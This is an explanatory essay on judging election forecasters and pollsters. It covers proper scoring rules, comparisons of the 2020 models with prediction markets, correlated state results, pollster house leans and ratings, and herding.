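- **On the expected margin,** they tie, because both missed by 14 points.
- **On the whole distribution,** D is better, with a CRPS of 9.7 to C's 12.9. The density favours D overwhelmingly, since the result was seven spreads from what C expected and less than two from what D expected.

D's wide spread would not have helped in an ordinary election. C has the higher density whenever the result is within about 3.4 points of the forecast, or between roughly +0.6 and +7.4. The landslide example therefore doesn't show that cautious forecasts are better in general, only that a forecast can give the right winner a high probability while almost ruling out the actual margin.

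Madeka recommends scoring forecasters with the CRPS, under the name "CDF score". The data were hard to get in 2017, because few forecasters published full distributions and even fewer archived them.

### When the verdict changes

A poll on its own can't receive a density score or a CRPS, because it doesn't give a probability distribution for the final margin. A forecaster has to add a model of the poll's likely error. *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), another post on Gelman's blog, distinguishes between the current polls, the polls just before the election and the result. Polls can move during a campaign and still be wrong at the end, so the forecaster has to widen the distribution to allow for both, and perhaps shift it.

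The win probability implied by a poll depends a good deal on the error model. Trafalgar's final Arizona poll had Trump ahead by 2.5 points. Biden's chance of winning is 20% if the spread around that figure is 3 points, and 35% if it is 6.6 points, which matches the errors Morris found in past polls. Trafalgar published neither number, so a Brier score for this poll would partly reflect the scorer's choice of spread. The rule for narrow misses avoids this problem because it needs only the two margins.

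The 4-point spread for A and B is also fairly confident. Volkening, Linder and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, measured FiveThirtyEight's published ranges for swing-state margins in 2016. Those meant to contain the result 80% of the time were about 13 to 19 points wide, which implies spreads of roughly 5 to 7.5 points if the distributions were bell curves. With a spread of 6 for both forecasters, A gives Biden a 91% chance and B gives him 43%. B still has the better margin forecast, but its density at the actual result is now only twice A's, and the CRPS is 4.6 for A and 1.6 for B. The halfway point between the two forecasts is still Biden +3.5.

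Unequal spreads can reverse the verdict. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting gives the log score of a bell curve as a penalty, where lower is better:

½ ln(2π*s*²) + (*y* − *μ*)²/(2*s*²)

The first term penalizes vagueness because it grows with the spread, and the second penalizes misplaced confidence because it depends on how many spreads separate the forecast from the result. If B still forecast Trump +1 but with a spread of only half a point, B would give Trump a 98% chance of winning, and a result of Biden +0.6 would be more than three spreads away. B's density at the result would fall from 0.092 to 0.005, and A's would be almost four times B's.

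Under the CRPS, by contrast, B still scores far better than A, at 1.3 against 5.2. B's score rises only 0.1, from 1.2, because the CRPS penalizes a distant result roughly in proportion to the distance, while the log score of a bell curve penalizes it by the square. Both scores are proper, so the choice between them depends on how heavily one wants to penalize misplaced certainty. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data.

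The best score therefore depends on what the forecast is for. The ordinary CRPS counts every threshold equally, but Waghmare and Ziegel describe versions that give some thresholds more weight, for users who care more about certain outcomes. Putting all the weight on the threshold at zero gives the Brier score for the winner, which is a reasonable choice for someone whose only decision depends on who wins. Someone making an even-money bet on the winner would have done well to follow A, but someone betting on whether Biden would win by more than 4 points would have done well to follow B, who gave that an 11% chance while A gave it 84%.

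Some sensible scoring choices fall between those extremes. If we count only thresholds within 5 points of a tie and weight them equally, A scores 3.5 and B scores 1.2 in the original example. If we count only those within 1 point, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.58, so A is now better. A campaign that wants to know whether a state is competitive might prefer the wider range, and a newsroom preparing to declare a winner might prefer the narrower one. But when choosing a forecaster for the next election, even the newsroom has reason to look at margins, because detecting a consistent lean takes fewer races with margins than with calls.

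## Comparing the 2020 models and betting markets across linked states

A presidential election has one winner, so the 2020 result is little evidence of whether The Economist's 97% chance for Biden was a better forecast than FiveThirtyEight's 89%. But both models also gave a probability for every state and the District of Columbia, and PredictIt ran a prediction market on each. Several analysts therefore compared the models and the market by adding up their scores on these 51 results.

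### The state scores of 2020

*Scoring 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, evaluated the probabilities from the night before the election with the base-2 log score, which is measured in *bits*. A forecaster loses one bit for each halving of the probability given to the actual result, so a 50% forecast loses one bit per state. In the code, which zackmdavis published as *logarithmic scores for state-by-state predictions of U.S. presidential election 2020*, The Economist gives Biden a 3.85% chance in Alaska. Trump won there, so The Economist scored log₂(0.9615), or −0.06 bits. FiveThirtyEight gave Biden 15% and scored −0.23.

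The post gives totals for all the states and for 12 uncertain ones. The last column is the difference.

| Forecaster | All 51 | 12 uncertain states | Other 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | −7.51 | −7.36 | −0.15 |
| FiveThirtyEight | −9.24 | −7.89 | −1.35 |
| PredictIt | −12.14 | −7.40 | −4.74 |

PredictIt ranks last over the whole country, but most of the gap comes from the 39 other states. Market prices are poor estimates of the probability of near-certain outcomes. A trader who buys a contract at 95 cents ties up money for a small profit even if it pays out the full dollar, and PredictIt took a tenth of that profit in fees, so few people bother to push the price higher.

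The Economist and PredictIt performed almost equally well in the 12 uncertain states, but the choice of states helped the market. A state counted as uncertain if at least two of the three forecasters gave Biden a 10% to 90% chance of winning. That rule excluded Wisconsin, where both models gave Biden more than a 90% chance and PredictIt's price for a Biden win was only 70 cents. Biden won Wisconsin, so including it would have put the market further behind.

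Crane and Vinson, in *Models vs. Markets*, found that FiveThirtyEight and PredictIt were about equally accurate and well calibrated. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* compares The Economist with PredictIt in 13 battleground states. On the eve of the election, The Economist's average Brier score was 0.134 and PredictIt's was 0.141. A simple average of the two forecasts scored 0.123, better than either. The average could never beat both forecasts in the same state, but it reduced the worst errors of each. The model had given Biden too high a chance in Florida and North Carolina, and the market had given him too low a chance in Minnesota and New Hampshire.

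The Economist's narrow lead over PredictIt depended on Wisconsin, which Trump lost by less than a point. If he had won the state, The Economist's average Brier score across all 13 states would have risen to 0.206 and PredictIt's to only 0.169, reversing their ranking.

### What easy states do to a score

A forecaster can get an excellent score over 51 contests without knowing much about the close ones. After Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney in 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality hired Gwern Branwen to score the forecasters. The first column of figures below gives Branwen's Brier scores for the whole country. The second, calculated from the state probabilities in Branwen's *2012 election predictions*, covers the six states where Nate Silver gave Obama a chance between 10% and 90%: Colorado, Florida, Iowa, New Hampshire, North Carolina and Virginia.

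| Forecaster | Whole country | Six close states |
|---|---|---|
| Drew Linzer, political scientist | 0.004 | 0.027 |
| Sam Wang and Ferguson | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| Nate Silver | 0.009 | 0.075 |
| Intrade, a prediction market | 0.028 | 0.185 |
| Certain in 45 states, 50% in the six | 0.029 | 0.250 |
| Every state votes as in 2008 | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| 50% everywhere | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Intrade's score of 0.028 was only slightly better than the 0.029 that someone would have got by knowing the 45 safe states and giving each candidate a 50% chance in the other six. A coin flip in every state would have scored 0.250. In the six close states, Intrade did worse than a person who assumed that each would vote as it had in 2008.

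Those six states account for 97% of Silver's total penalty, and Florida alone for more than half. The other 45 mostly lower the average. Removing them doesn't change who leads here, but it shows how few results the ranking depends on. The ranking also changes when forecasts are judged on Obama's state vote shares. Silver had the smallest error on those, while Linzer, who did best at predicting winners, ranked sixth.

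### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

The close states are also limited as evidence because their results are linked. All eight of FiveThirtyEight's swing-state averages were too favourable to Biden in 2020. A forecaster who leaned a few points further towards Trump would have predicted the margin better in most of those states. Adding up the state scores as if they were independent would count the benefit of that single lean several times.

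Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for how much this matters. Suppose that a forecaster has the same chance of being right in every state, and that being right in one state has a correlation of *ρ* with being right in any other state in the same election. Results from different elections are independent. After *T* elections with *N* states each, the variance of the forecaster's hit rate is

*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/(*NT*) + *σ*²*ρ*/*T*

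where *σ*² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. Adding states shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second. Only more elections can shrink that.

For a single election, the formula implies that *N* states with correlation *ρ* provide as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Fifty states are therefore equivalent to 8.5 independent tests if the correlation is 0.1, 4.6 if it is 0.2, and 2 if it is 0.5. Splitting the states into counties wouldn't help, because the number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, and neighbouring counties are probably more alike than states are. Grimmer and colleagues consider even these numbers too high, since real forecasters don't have the same chance of being right in Wyoming as in Georgia.

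### Scoring the second state given the first

David Schneider-Joseph and Oscar Cunningham pointed out this problem to the author of the LessWrong post, who added a correction. The log score allows a neat remedy. Score the first state as usual, then score the second by the probability that the forecaster gave to its result *given the result in the first*. Since

P(both results) = P(first result) × P(second result, given the first)

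and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the two scores add up to the log of the probability for the exact pair of results. It makes no difference which state comes first.

Suppose forecaster E gives Biden an 80% chance in each of two similar states and expects them to vote alike. E gives Biden a 75% chance of winning both, Trump a 15% chance of winning both, and each of the two possible splits a 5% chance. Forecaster F gives Biden a 65% chance in each state and treats them as unrelated. Trump then wins both.

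When each state is scored separately, E gets log₂(0.20), or −2.32, per state, for a total of −4.64. F gets log₂(0.35), or −1.51, per state, for a total of −3.03, so F seems to have done much better.

We can instead score the second state given the result in the first. E still loses 2.32 bits for giving Trump only a 20% chance in the first state. But given that Trump won there, E's forecast put his chance in the second at 15/20, or 75%, so E loses only another 0.42 bits. E's total is −2.74. F's stays at −3.03 because F treated the two results as independent. So E forecast the two results better than F did, and scoring the states separately had penalized E twice for one mistake.

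| Result | E, scored separately | E, second given first | F, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden wins both | −0.64 | −0.42 | −1.24 |
| Trump wins both | −4.64 | −2.74 | −3.03 |
| One each | −2.64 | −4.32 | −2.14 |

The remedy helps E in some cases, but E loses more than before when the states split, because it forecast that they would probably vote alike. If a forecaster is certain that two states will vote alike and they do, the second state adds nothing to the score.

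A commenter on the LessWrong post rescored the two models using the probability each gave to the full map of state results. The Economist scored −7.84 and FiveThirtyEight −9.03, so their order didn't change. PredictIt can't be scored this way because separate markets for each state don't show how traders expected the states to move together.

If the new scores are in bits, like the old ones, The Economist gave the actual map about 2.3 times as much probability as FiveThirtyEight did. A reader who started with no preference and thought one of the two models was exactly right should now favour The Economist's by about 70 to 30. The physicist Ted Bunn expected this kind of result in *Ranking the election forecasters*, where he discusses the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg's proposal to rank models by the probability they gave the exact map. Bunn thought the method was right but doubted it would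 settle much, since serious models would probably give similar probabilities. If one model gave the map 0.8% and another gave it 0.5%, a reader's opinion would still depend mainly on what they had thought beforehand.

### Did the markets do better than the models?

Bettors and forecasters also argued about the national odds. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about a 10% chance and the betting markets gave him about 35%. He lost, but only narrowly in the states that decided the election. Supporters of the markets argued that such a close result favoured the 35% estimate over the 10% one. Mashayekhi (2020), in *Betting markets called the presidential election more accurately than polls*, reported that people in the betting business were already making this argument two weeks after the vote.

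FiveThirtyEight's defenders replied that an outcome given a 10% chance should sometimes nearly happen, and occasionally happen. Over years of forecasts, the site's probabilities had matched the results well or been slightly too cautious. On this view, one close election was no reason to judge its forecasts more harshly.

The market supporters are right that a narrow win is different evidence from an easy one. Trump needed Wisconsin even to tie in the electoral college, and he lost it by only 0.6 points. Suppose that both forecasts describe Biden's margin in the deciding state with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. FiveThirtyEight's 89% chance of a Biden win then implies an expected lead of about 5 points, and the markets' 65% implies about 1.5. On these assumptions, a margin of 0.6 was about 1.8 times as likely under the markets' forecast as under FiveThirtyEight's. Biden's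 victory alone was 1.4 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's, so taking the margin into account changes which forecast the result favors.

But 1.8 to 1 is weak evidence, so the defenders have a point. Someone who trusted FiveThirtyEight over the markets by 3 to 1, based on the past record, should still trust it by about 5 to 3.

Much of the argument came from confusing whether FiveThirtyEight's 89% was a good forecast with whether it was better than the betting markets' forecast. The first question depends on the polling results, how often polls had missed by enough to matter, and how FiveThirtyEight's earlier probabilities had turned out, not on the betting odds. The second depends on how much probability each forecast gave to the same result. A well-calibrated forecaster can lose that comparison to someone with better information or a lucky bias.

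*How Prediction Markets Beat Polls* argues that the betting markets had better information. FiveThirtyEight favoured Biden in Florida, North Carolina and Georgia, while PredictIt's traders favoured Trump in all three and were wrong only about Georgia. The traders were also more confident than FiveThirtyEight that Trump would win Texas, Ohio and Iowa, which he did. The post suggests that they allowed for the polling errors of 2016 and gave weight to RealClearPolitics' averages, which included more pollsters favourable to Trump.

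As a commenter on that post objected, counting these six states separately counts one shared error several times. Anyone who leaned towards Trump for any reason would have looked perceptive in most of them. The post acknowledges that PredictIt's traders may just have been unusually pro-Trump, and their behaviour after the election supports this. On 8 November, the day after news organizations declared Biden the winner, PredictIt's prices still gave him only an 86% chance in Arizona. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* describes bettors still paying up to 9 cents late that month for a Trump win by 280 or more electoral votes, which would have required overturning the result in states like California. This doesn't prove that the pre-election odds were worthless, but it makes partisanship at least as plausible an explanation for them as insight.

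Another way to compare a model with a market is to test whether trading on the model's probabilities would have made money. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* simulates a trader who starts with $1,000 for each of the 13 battleground states and trades on The Economist's probabilities every day from April. The trader ends with $15,045, a profit of 16%, but would have roughly broken even, with $13,038, by selling everything on the eve of the election. Nearly all the profit therefore came from holding positions until the results. It would have been a small loss if Trump had won Arizona and Wisconsin, which he lost by a combined 31,141 votes.

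Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, applied the same test to three models of the 2024 election. They prefer it to averaging daily Brier scores, which can reward a faulty model. If a model swings too far towards the eventual winner and then predictably swings back, its average score improves, but a trader who followed it would have bought high and sold low. The models failed to beat the market on the presidency but beat it in less prominent races with fewer traders, according to Barnard College's *Professor Rajiv Sethi Publishes New Research* (2025). This pattern seems more believable than either models or markets doing better in every race.

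### Barnett's test of FiveThirtyEight

In *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023), Arnold Barnett and a co-author examined only whether FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were consistent with the results, and did not assess the betting markets. They used the site's final probabilities for 56 contests: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, and the five congressional districts in Maine and Nebraska that choose their own electors.

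The first test adds up the underdogs' chances of winning. If the probabilities were right, about 5.2 underdogs should have won, but only three did: Trump in Florida, North Carolina and Maine's northern district. If the contests were independent, three or fewer underdogs would win 24% of the time, so the result gives no sign that the site was overconfident about winners.

The second test covers the nine states that FiveThirtyEight thought most likely to decide the election. Its probabilities implied that Trump would win 1.8 of them on average, and he won two. To allow for links between the states, Barnett and a co-author looked at how often each pair had voted for the same candidate from 1976 to 2016. They then estimated the probability of each possible number of Trump wins, and two was the most likely, at 38%.

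Their estimate probably makes the links between states too weak. They calculated that Trump needed at least seven of the nine states to win the election and put the chance of that at 1.1%, while FiveThirtyEight itself gave him about a 10% chance of winning. Stronger links would spread his possible number of state wins more widely, but winning two would still be unremarkable.

FiveThirtyEight did poorly on the third test, which covered vote shares. Barnett and the co-author used the site's published range for Trump's share in each state to work out a full bell curve, then found the percentile where his actual share fell. The percentiles should average about 50 if the curves were accurate, but they averaged 69.5. Trump beat his forecast share in 47 of the 51 places, and the average difference across all 51 was 1.9 points in his favor. This had little effect on the calls because most states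 weren't close. In Idaho, for instance, he got 63.8% instead of the forecast 59.5%.

If the states were independent, the average percentile would have a standard error of about 4 points, and an average of 69.5 would be almost impossible for accurate forecasts. Barnett and the co-author doubled the standard error to allow for links between states, which gave a *p*-value of 0.016. This means accurate forecasts would produce an average at least that far from 50 only 1.6% of the time. They concluded that the forecasts of Trump's share were not all accurate.

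I would put less weight on that figure than on the others, because it is very sensitive to the links.

Doubling the standard error amounts to assuming an average correlation of only about 0.06 between the states' percentiles. With an average correlation above 0.1, the result would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level. The forecasts clearly understated Trump's support, but a shared error of that size may have been within the range FiveThirtyEight allowed for.

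### How many elections would it take?

If one election provides only a handful of independent tests, we can wait for more elections to judge the forecasts. Grimmer and colleagues estimate that this would take decades to millennia using forecasts of the national winner, and they also tested whether state forecasts would shorten the wait.

The study treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and used it to generate election maps, so the states moved together as they do in the model. This made the model a perfect forecaster, which the study compared with four others over as many as 1,000 simulated elections. The table shows how many years passed before the perfect forecaster's better record could be distinguished from luck at the usual 95% level.

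| Rival forecast | State Brier score | State calls | Error on electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's from 2016 | 56 | 108 | 156 |
| The Cycle | 68 | 220 | 2,612 |
| The Economist | 84 | 1,268 | Over 4,000 |
| PredictIt | 88 | 92 | 176 |

Comparing state probabilities is the fastest way to distinguish a forecaster from a perfect one, but it still takes at least 56 years. Comparing state calls takes far longer for The Economist, presumably because it named nearly the same winners as the perfect forecaster. These times are best-case estimates, since the simulation assumes that polls, parties and voters never change.

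Figures that Grimmer and colleagues collected support Gelman's case, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, for scoring margins instead of winners, at least when the alternative forecast is always an even split. From 2008 to 2020, FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts missed the national two-party vote share by 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.75 points. The even-split forecast would have missed by about 3.7, 2.0, 1.1 and 2.3. FiveThirtyEight was closer in all four elections, and its average error was less than half as large. If the two methods were equally good, FiveThirtyEight would still be closer all four times with a probability of one in 16, so this isn't proof, but it is a lot to learn from 16 years when counting winners would take 96.

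Margins help much less in choosing between serious forecasters. Some political scientists forecast elections from "fundamentals" such as economic growth and the president's popularity, often months ahead. Over the same four elections, the average of their forecasts missed the vote share by 1.0 point, compared with 0.9 for the forecasts that used polls. The poll-based forecasts did better in 2008 and 2012, and the fundamentals forecasts did better in 2016 and 2020. The last column of the table also supports this. An electoral-vote total gives more information than the winner alone, yet separating The Economist from the perfect forecaster took longest when forecasts were judged by that total.

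Gelman accepts this, even for the Economist model he worked on. Grimmer and colleagues answered that without a way to check a model's probabilities, nobody can tell whether its daily changes mean any more than a television pundit's hunches. Gelman largely agreed, but said that people will combine the polls into a forecast anyway, so someone may as well do it carefully.

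## Whether a close miss shows skill

A pollster can come close to the result in one election without being better than its rivals. Some pollsters have a *house lean*, a steady tendency to show one party higher than other pollsters do. When most polls underestimate that party, the lean cancels part of the shared error and the pollster looks unusually accurate.

### How a lean cancels the shared error

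Suppose most polls overstate Democrats by 5 points, and one pollster's results are always 4 points more Republican than everyone else's. Its polls then miss by only 1 point. If the shared error is zero at the next election, that pollster misses by 4 points while its rivals are right on average.

Let *b* be the shared error towards Democrats and *h* the pollster's lean towards Republicans. Then:

signed error = *b* − *h* + chance error

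Leaving chance aside, the leaning pollster is more accurate than a neutral one whenever *b* is more than half of *h*. So a 4-point Republican lean helps in any year when the other polls overstate Democrats by more than 2 points.

The table applies this to an imaginary pollster with a steady 4-point Republican lean. For 2016 to 2024, the shared errors are the average signed errors that AAPOR (2025) calculated for polls of all offices. The 2026 figure comes from *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026) and covers only the national House vote.

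| Year | Shared error | Neutral pollster's miss | Leaning pollster's miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 towards Democrats | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 2018 | 0.1 towards Democrats | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| 2020 | 4.6 towards Democrats | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 0.6 towards Republicans | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 2.7 towards Democrats | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2026 | about 4 towards Republicans | about 4 | about 8 |

The leaning pollster would have beaten the neutral one in all three presidential elections and lost to it in all three midterms. Someone who followed only presidential elections would have had good reason to think the leaning pollster was better.

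Random error makes the pattern harder to spot. If each poll also has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the leaning pollster misses by 3.3 points on average when the shared error is 5 points, and the neutral one misses by 5.4. With no shared error, the leaning pollster misses by 4.7 points on average and the neutral one by 3.2.

Republican-affiliated firms were slightly more accurate than others in 2024, but AAPOR did not find the same advantage in 2022. Its task force suggested that these firms may release Republican-friendly numbers in most elections, which would make them more accurate only when the average poll overstates Democratic support.

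### Trafalgar after 2020

In the five swing states compared earlier, Trafalgar's final 2020 polls were on average 6.8 points more Republican than FiveThirtyEight's averages. Those averages were 4.4 points too favourable to Biden, so Trafalgar's polls were 2.4 points too favourable to Trump. If Trafalgar kept the same lean, it could expect to miss by around 7 points in a year when other polls were right.

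The 2022 midterms were such a year, at least on average, and Trafalgar did even worse in some races. The table shows two examples from Campbell beside earlier polls by the firm.

| Race | Trafalgar's final poll | Result | Error towards Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia governor, 2018 | Kemp (R) +12 | Kemp by under 2 | Over 10 |
| Georgia Senate runoff, January 2021 | Ossoff (D) +0.9 | Ossoff +1.2 | 0.3 |
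| Georgia Senate runoff, January 2021 | Loeffler (R) +1.3 | Warnock (D) +2.1 | 3.4 |
| California recall, September 2021 | Newsom (D) stays, +9 | Stays, about +24 | About 15 |
| Virginia governor, 2021 | Youngkin (R) +2 | Youngkin +1.9 | 0.1 |
| Michigan governor, 2022 | Dixon (R) slightly ahead | Whitmer (D) +10.5 | Over 10.5 |
| New Hampshire Senate, 2022 | Bolduc (R) slightly ahead | Hassan (D) +9 | Over 9 |

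All seven errors favoured Republicans, but they ranged from almost nothing to about 15 points. A steady lean can't explain that range by itself. Part of the variation came from errors that other pollsters also made. In California, FiveThirtyEight's average had Newsom surviving by 16 points, so Trafalgar shared roughly 8 points of its miss with other polls, and about 7 came from its own lean. In New Hampshire, RealClearPolitics' average also missed, by more than 4 points.

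FiveThirtyEight raised Trafalgar's grade from C− to A− after 2020, then lowered it to B in March 2023. By September 2024, Trafalgar's rating was 0.7 out of 3 on a new scale.

Well before the 2022 misses, Morris (2021), in *What people are missing about the state of the polls*, called Trafalgar's A− grade "puzzling and obfuscating" because the firm's methods were opaque and its results for some groups were implausible. One of its polls had 30% of Black voters supporting Trump, when the real figure was about 8%. Another had him winning young voters by 14 points, but he lost them by 30. A small sample would not explain the first error, because even with only 100 Black voters in the poll, the margin of error around 8% would be about 5 points.

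Morris also objected to the grade's effect on FiveThirtyEight's average. When Trafalgar's polls of the California recall came out, the high grade gave them extra weight, and the average moved heavily towards them. He proposed giving more weight to pollsters who explain their methods, or leaving out those whose data nobody can trust.

FiveThirtyEight had estimated Trafalgar's lean at only 1.3 points towards Republicans, after an adjustment for luck. Comparing polls only with results can hide a lean, because the error that polls share can offset it. The imaginary pollster in the first table always leans 4 points Republican, yet its average signed error over 2016, 2018 and 2020 is just 1.4 points. Comparing it with other pollsters in the same races would reveal the rest. Morris was later able to change the ratings himself. His *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at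 538* describes grades for 540 pollsters based on both accuracy and transparency, so Trafalgar's 0.7 reflects more than its misses.

Trafalgar's 2026 record is less clear. *Trafalgar Senate polls, September 2026*, a post on the forum Free Republic (Trump20162020, 2026), lists mid-September polls with Democrats ahead by 7 points in Georgia, 4 in Ohio and 1 in Texas. The Democrats won by 18.1, 5.0 and 12.1 points. But the Georgia and Texas polls were only 1.6 points more Republican than RealClearPolitics' final averages, so other pollsters shared most of the error in those two states.

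Opinion can also change between September and November. *Troy Jackson's chances of beating Susan Collins* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the New York Times/Siena poll of Maine's Senate race had the Republican, Susan Collins, ahead by 3 points in mid-September and the Democrat, Troy Jackson, ahead by 6 at the end of the campaign.

Trafalgar's final polls reportedly had Republicans ahead in the Senate races in Iowa, Maine, Mississippi, South Carolina and Texas, all of which Democrats won. If so, Trafalgar missed the Texas margin by more than 12 points. Its Mississippi call could still have been a close miss, since the Democrat won by only 0.8 points.

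### AtlasIntel and Ann Selzer

AtlasIntel's record is harder to put down to a fixed lean. After coming first in FiveThirtyEight's ranking for 2020, it came first in Silver's for 2024, according to Plummer (2025), in *GOP gets midterm warning from most accurate pollster*. In 2023–24 its polls missed by 1.5 points on average and overstated Democrats by only 0.1, and Silver Bulletin raised it to the top of its ratings. (On the simple average miss, the Republican firm OnMessage did slightly better, at 1.2 points.)

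A pollster that did well in 2020 and 2024 only because it leaned Republican should have done badly in 2026, when the shared error went the other way. AtlasIntel did not do badly that year. In the six toss-up Senate races, it was too favourable to the Democrat in four and to the Republican in two, and its average signed error was 0.3 points towards Democrats.

AtlasIntel's final poll of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points. The firm ranked itself first based on its own projection that they would win by 13.8. Rothschild also cites an independent estimate of roughly 13 points, which would still make the poll a good one.

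AtlasIntel did worse in New Hampshire's Senate race. It had the Democrat, Chris Pappas, ahead by 8.1 points (Stevenson, 2026, *Democrats lead all Senate races surveyed by ‘most accurate pollster’*), and he won by 13.8. Adding that race to the six toss-ups raises AtlasIntel's average miss from 2.4 points to 2.9. AtlasIntel had also lost first place in Silver's ratings by January 2026, when the Washington Post was first (Marquette University, 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2*).

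Ann Selzer, who for many years ran the Des Moines Register's Iowa Poll, had a long record of good polls before a very bad one:

- **In 2020,** her final poll had Trump ahead in Iowa by 7 points, 48% to 41%, when many other polls had the state close. He won by 8.2, so she missed by 1.2.
- **In 2024,** it had Harris ahead by 3 points, 47% to 44%. Trump won by 13.2, so she missed by 16.2.

Sampling luck can't explain Selzer's 2024 miss, which was larger than the margin of error on the lead, around 7 points for a sample of about 800 likely voters. A steady lean can't explain both polls either, because her results were more Republican than most pollsters' in 2020 and far more Democratic in 2024.

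Early in 2024, Silver named Selzer's firm among the top-rated pollsters, according to Political Wire. The firm's average miss for 2023–24 was 12.8 points, the largest of any pollster with at least five polls, and its average signed error was 14.8 points towards Democrats. The signed figure is presumably larger because it leaves out primaries, which have no Democrat running against a Republican. The firm still kept a B+ because the rating covered many earlier elections. The grade seems reasonable as a summary of the whole record, but it may be too generous if her methods had stopped working.

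### Ranking pollsters on six races

Newsweek ranked five pollsters by the average miss of their final polls in the six toss-up Senate races of 2026: Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Ohio and Texas. It used the results as they stood on 24 November. It included only pollsters that had polls in at least four of the six races and a grade of C or better from VoteHub, a site that rates pollsters.

| Pollster | Races | Average miss | Wrong winners |
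|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | 6 | 2.10 | None |
| AtlasIntel | 6 | 2.42 | None |
| YouGov | 5 | 3.98 | None |
| InsiderAdvantage | 4 | 4.88 | Iowa and Kansas |
| Emerson College | 4 | 7.15 | At least Maine |

InsiderAdvantage picked the wrong winner twice but had a smaller average miss than Emerson. It had the Republicans ahead by 1.5 points in Iowa and 1.1 in Kansas, and missed those margins by 5.7 and 6.5. Both polls were early. The Kansas poll finished on 14 October, nearly three weeks before the election, so some of its miss could come from a late change in opinion.

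Cameron reported that Emerson's final Maine poll had Collins ahead 50.6% to 49.4%, but Jackson won by about 6 points. Stevenson also describes Emerson's misses in Ohio and Texas as substantial. Every miss of more than 5 points in the ranking understated the Democrat. Sherrod Brown won Ohio by 5, so a miss that large there would have meant another wrong call. A wrong call in Texas would have required a miss of more than 12.1 points.

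The two firms also polled different races. Texas was the hardest of the six, and the Times/Siena, AtlasIntel and YouGov polls missed there by 5.0, 6.2 and 8.1 points. Emerson had a Texas poll in the ranking, but InsiderAdvantage did not. If we compare only Iowa, Kansas and Ohio, where the top four pollsters all had polls, AtlasIntel comes first with an average miss of 1.4 points, followed by the Times/Siena at 1.5, YouGov at 3.5 and InsiderAdvantage at 5.1.

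The gap between first and second place means very little, even over all six races. It is 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 1 point, based on how much the gap varied from race to race.

The Times/Siena polls may also have been lucky. Their printed margins of error averaged 4.4 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 points on the lead. Sampling error alone should then produce an average miss of about 3.6 points, but theirs was 2.1. Luck may not be the whole explanation, because weighting by party or past vote can make polls less variable than their printed margins of error imply. AtlasIntel's larger samples imply an average miss of about 2.2 points, close to its actual average.

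VoteHub's grades would not have predicted the order very well. VoteHub had given an A to the Times/Siena polls and to InsiderAdvantage, which finished fourth, and a B to the other three.

### How ratings allow for luck

Whoever finishes first among many pollsters has probably had some luck. If 40 equally good pollsters each polled six races, with chance errors that had a standard deviation of 4 points and no shared error, they would miss by 3.2 points on average. The luckiest would typically miss by an average of about 1.3 points, and would look more than twice as accurate as the rest in a ranking.

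FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters in two steps. Its data page, *pollster ratings*, defines *Advanced Plus-Minus* as a pollster's average error compared with that of other firms in the same races, adjusted for factors such as sample size and the time left until the election. This removes most of the advantage of polling easy races. *Predictive Plus-Minus* then estimates the pollster's future performance, and adjusts the scores of pollsters with short records towards the score expected of a pollster with little history.

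A simple version of that second step is

estimate = group average + *n*/(*n* + *k*) × (pollster's average − group average)

where *n* is the number of polls. The constant *k* is the variance of luck in a single poll divided by the variance in true skill between pollsters. The more luck matters, the larger *k* is, and the less a short record counts.

Silver's rule of thumb is that a pollster needs about 20 polls before its record means much. If we set *k* to 20, a pollster with 20 polls gets an estimate halfway between its own average and the group's. The five pollsters in Newsweek's ranking had a group average of 4.1 points. The Times/Siena had six polls, so its record counts for 6/26, or 23%, and its estimate is

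4.1 + 0.23 × (2.1 − 4.1) = 3.6

Emerson had only four polls, so its record gets a weight of 17% and its estimate is 4.6. The two pollsters are 5 points apart in the ranking but only about 1 point apart in a sensible forecast of their next performances.

This formula treats every poll as a separate test, but polls from the same election are linked, just as state results are. If the errors of 20 such polls had a correlation of 0.2, the polls would count as only about four independent polls under the formula for linked states, and the record should count for 17% instead of 50%. Twenty polls spread over several elections are much better evidence, especially if the shared errors in those elections ran in different directions.

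Long records are also hard to interpret, because pollsters who do badly may stop publishing. AAPOR found that firms that had polled for a cycle or two were the most accurate in 2024, ahead of both newcomers and the firms with the longest histories. Its task force thought this might partly reflect which firms had survived.

### Herding

Pollsters can also get closer to the result by *herding*, which means adjusting a poll's results towards those of other polls or holding back a poll that looks odd. Selzer was an exception, because she published a poll with Harris ahead in Iowa, which a pollster who herded would not have done.

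Suppose a pollster's own results have a chance error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the average of everyone else's polls has one of 1 point. If the pollster publishes a blend of one quarter its own result and three quarters the average, the standard deviation falls to

√((0.25 × 4)² + (0.75 × 1)²) = 1.25

If the polls share no error, blending a poll's result with the others cuts its average miss from 3.2 points to 1.0. But the pollster has learned nothing more about the voters, and readers, who could already see the other polls, now see less of what this one found. Blending also doesn't remove any error that the polls share.

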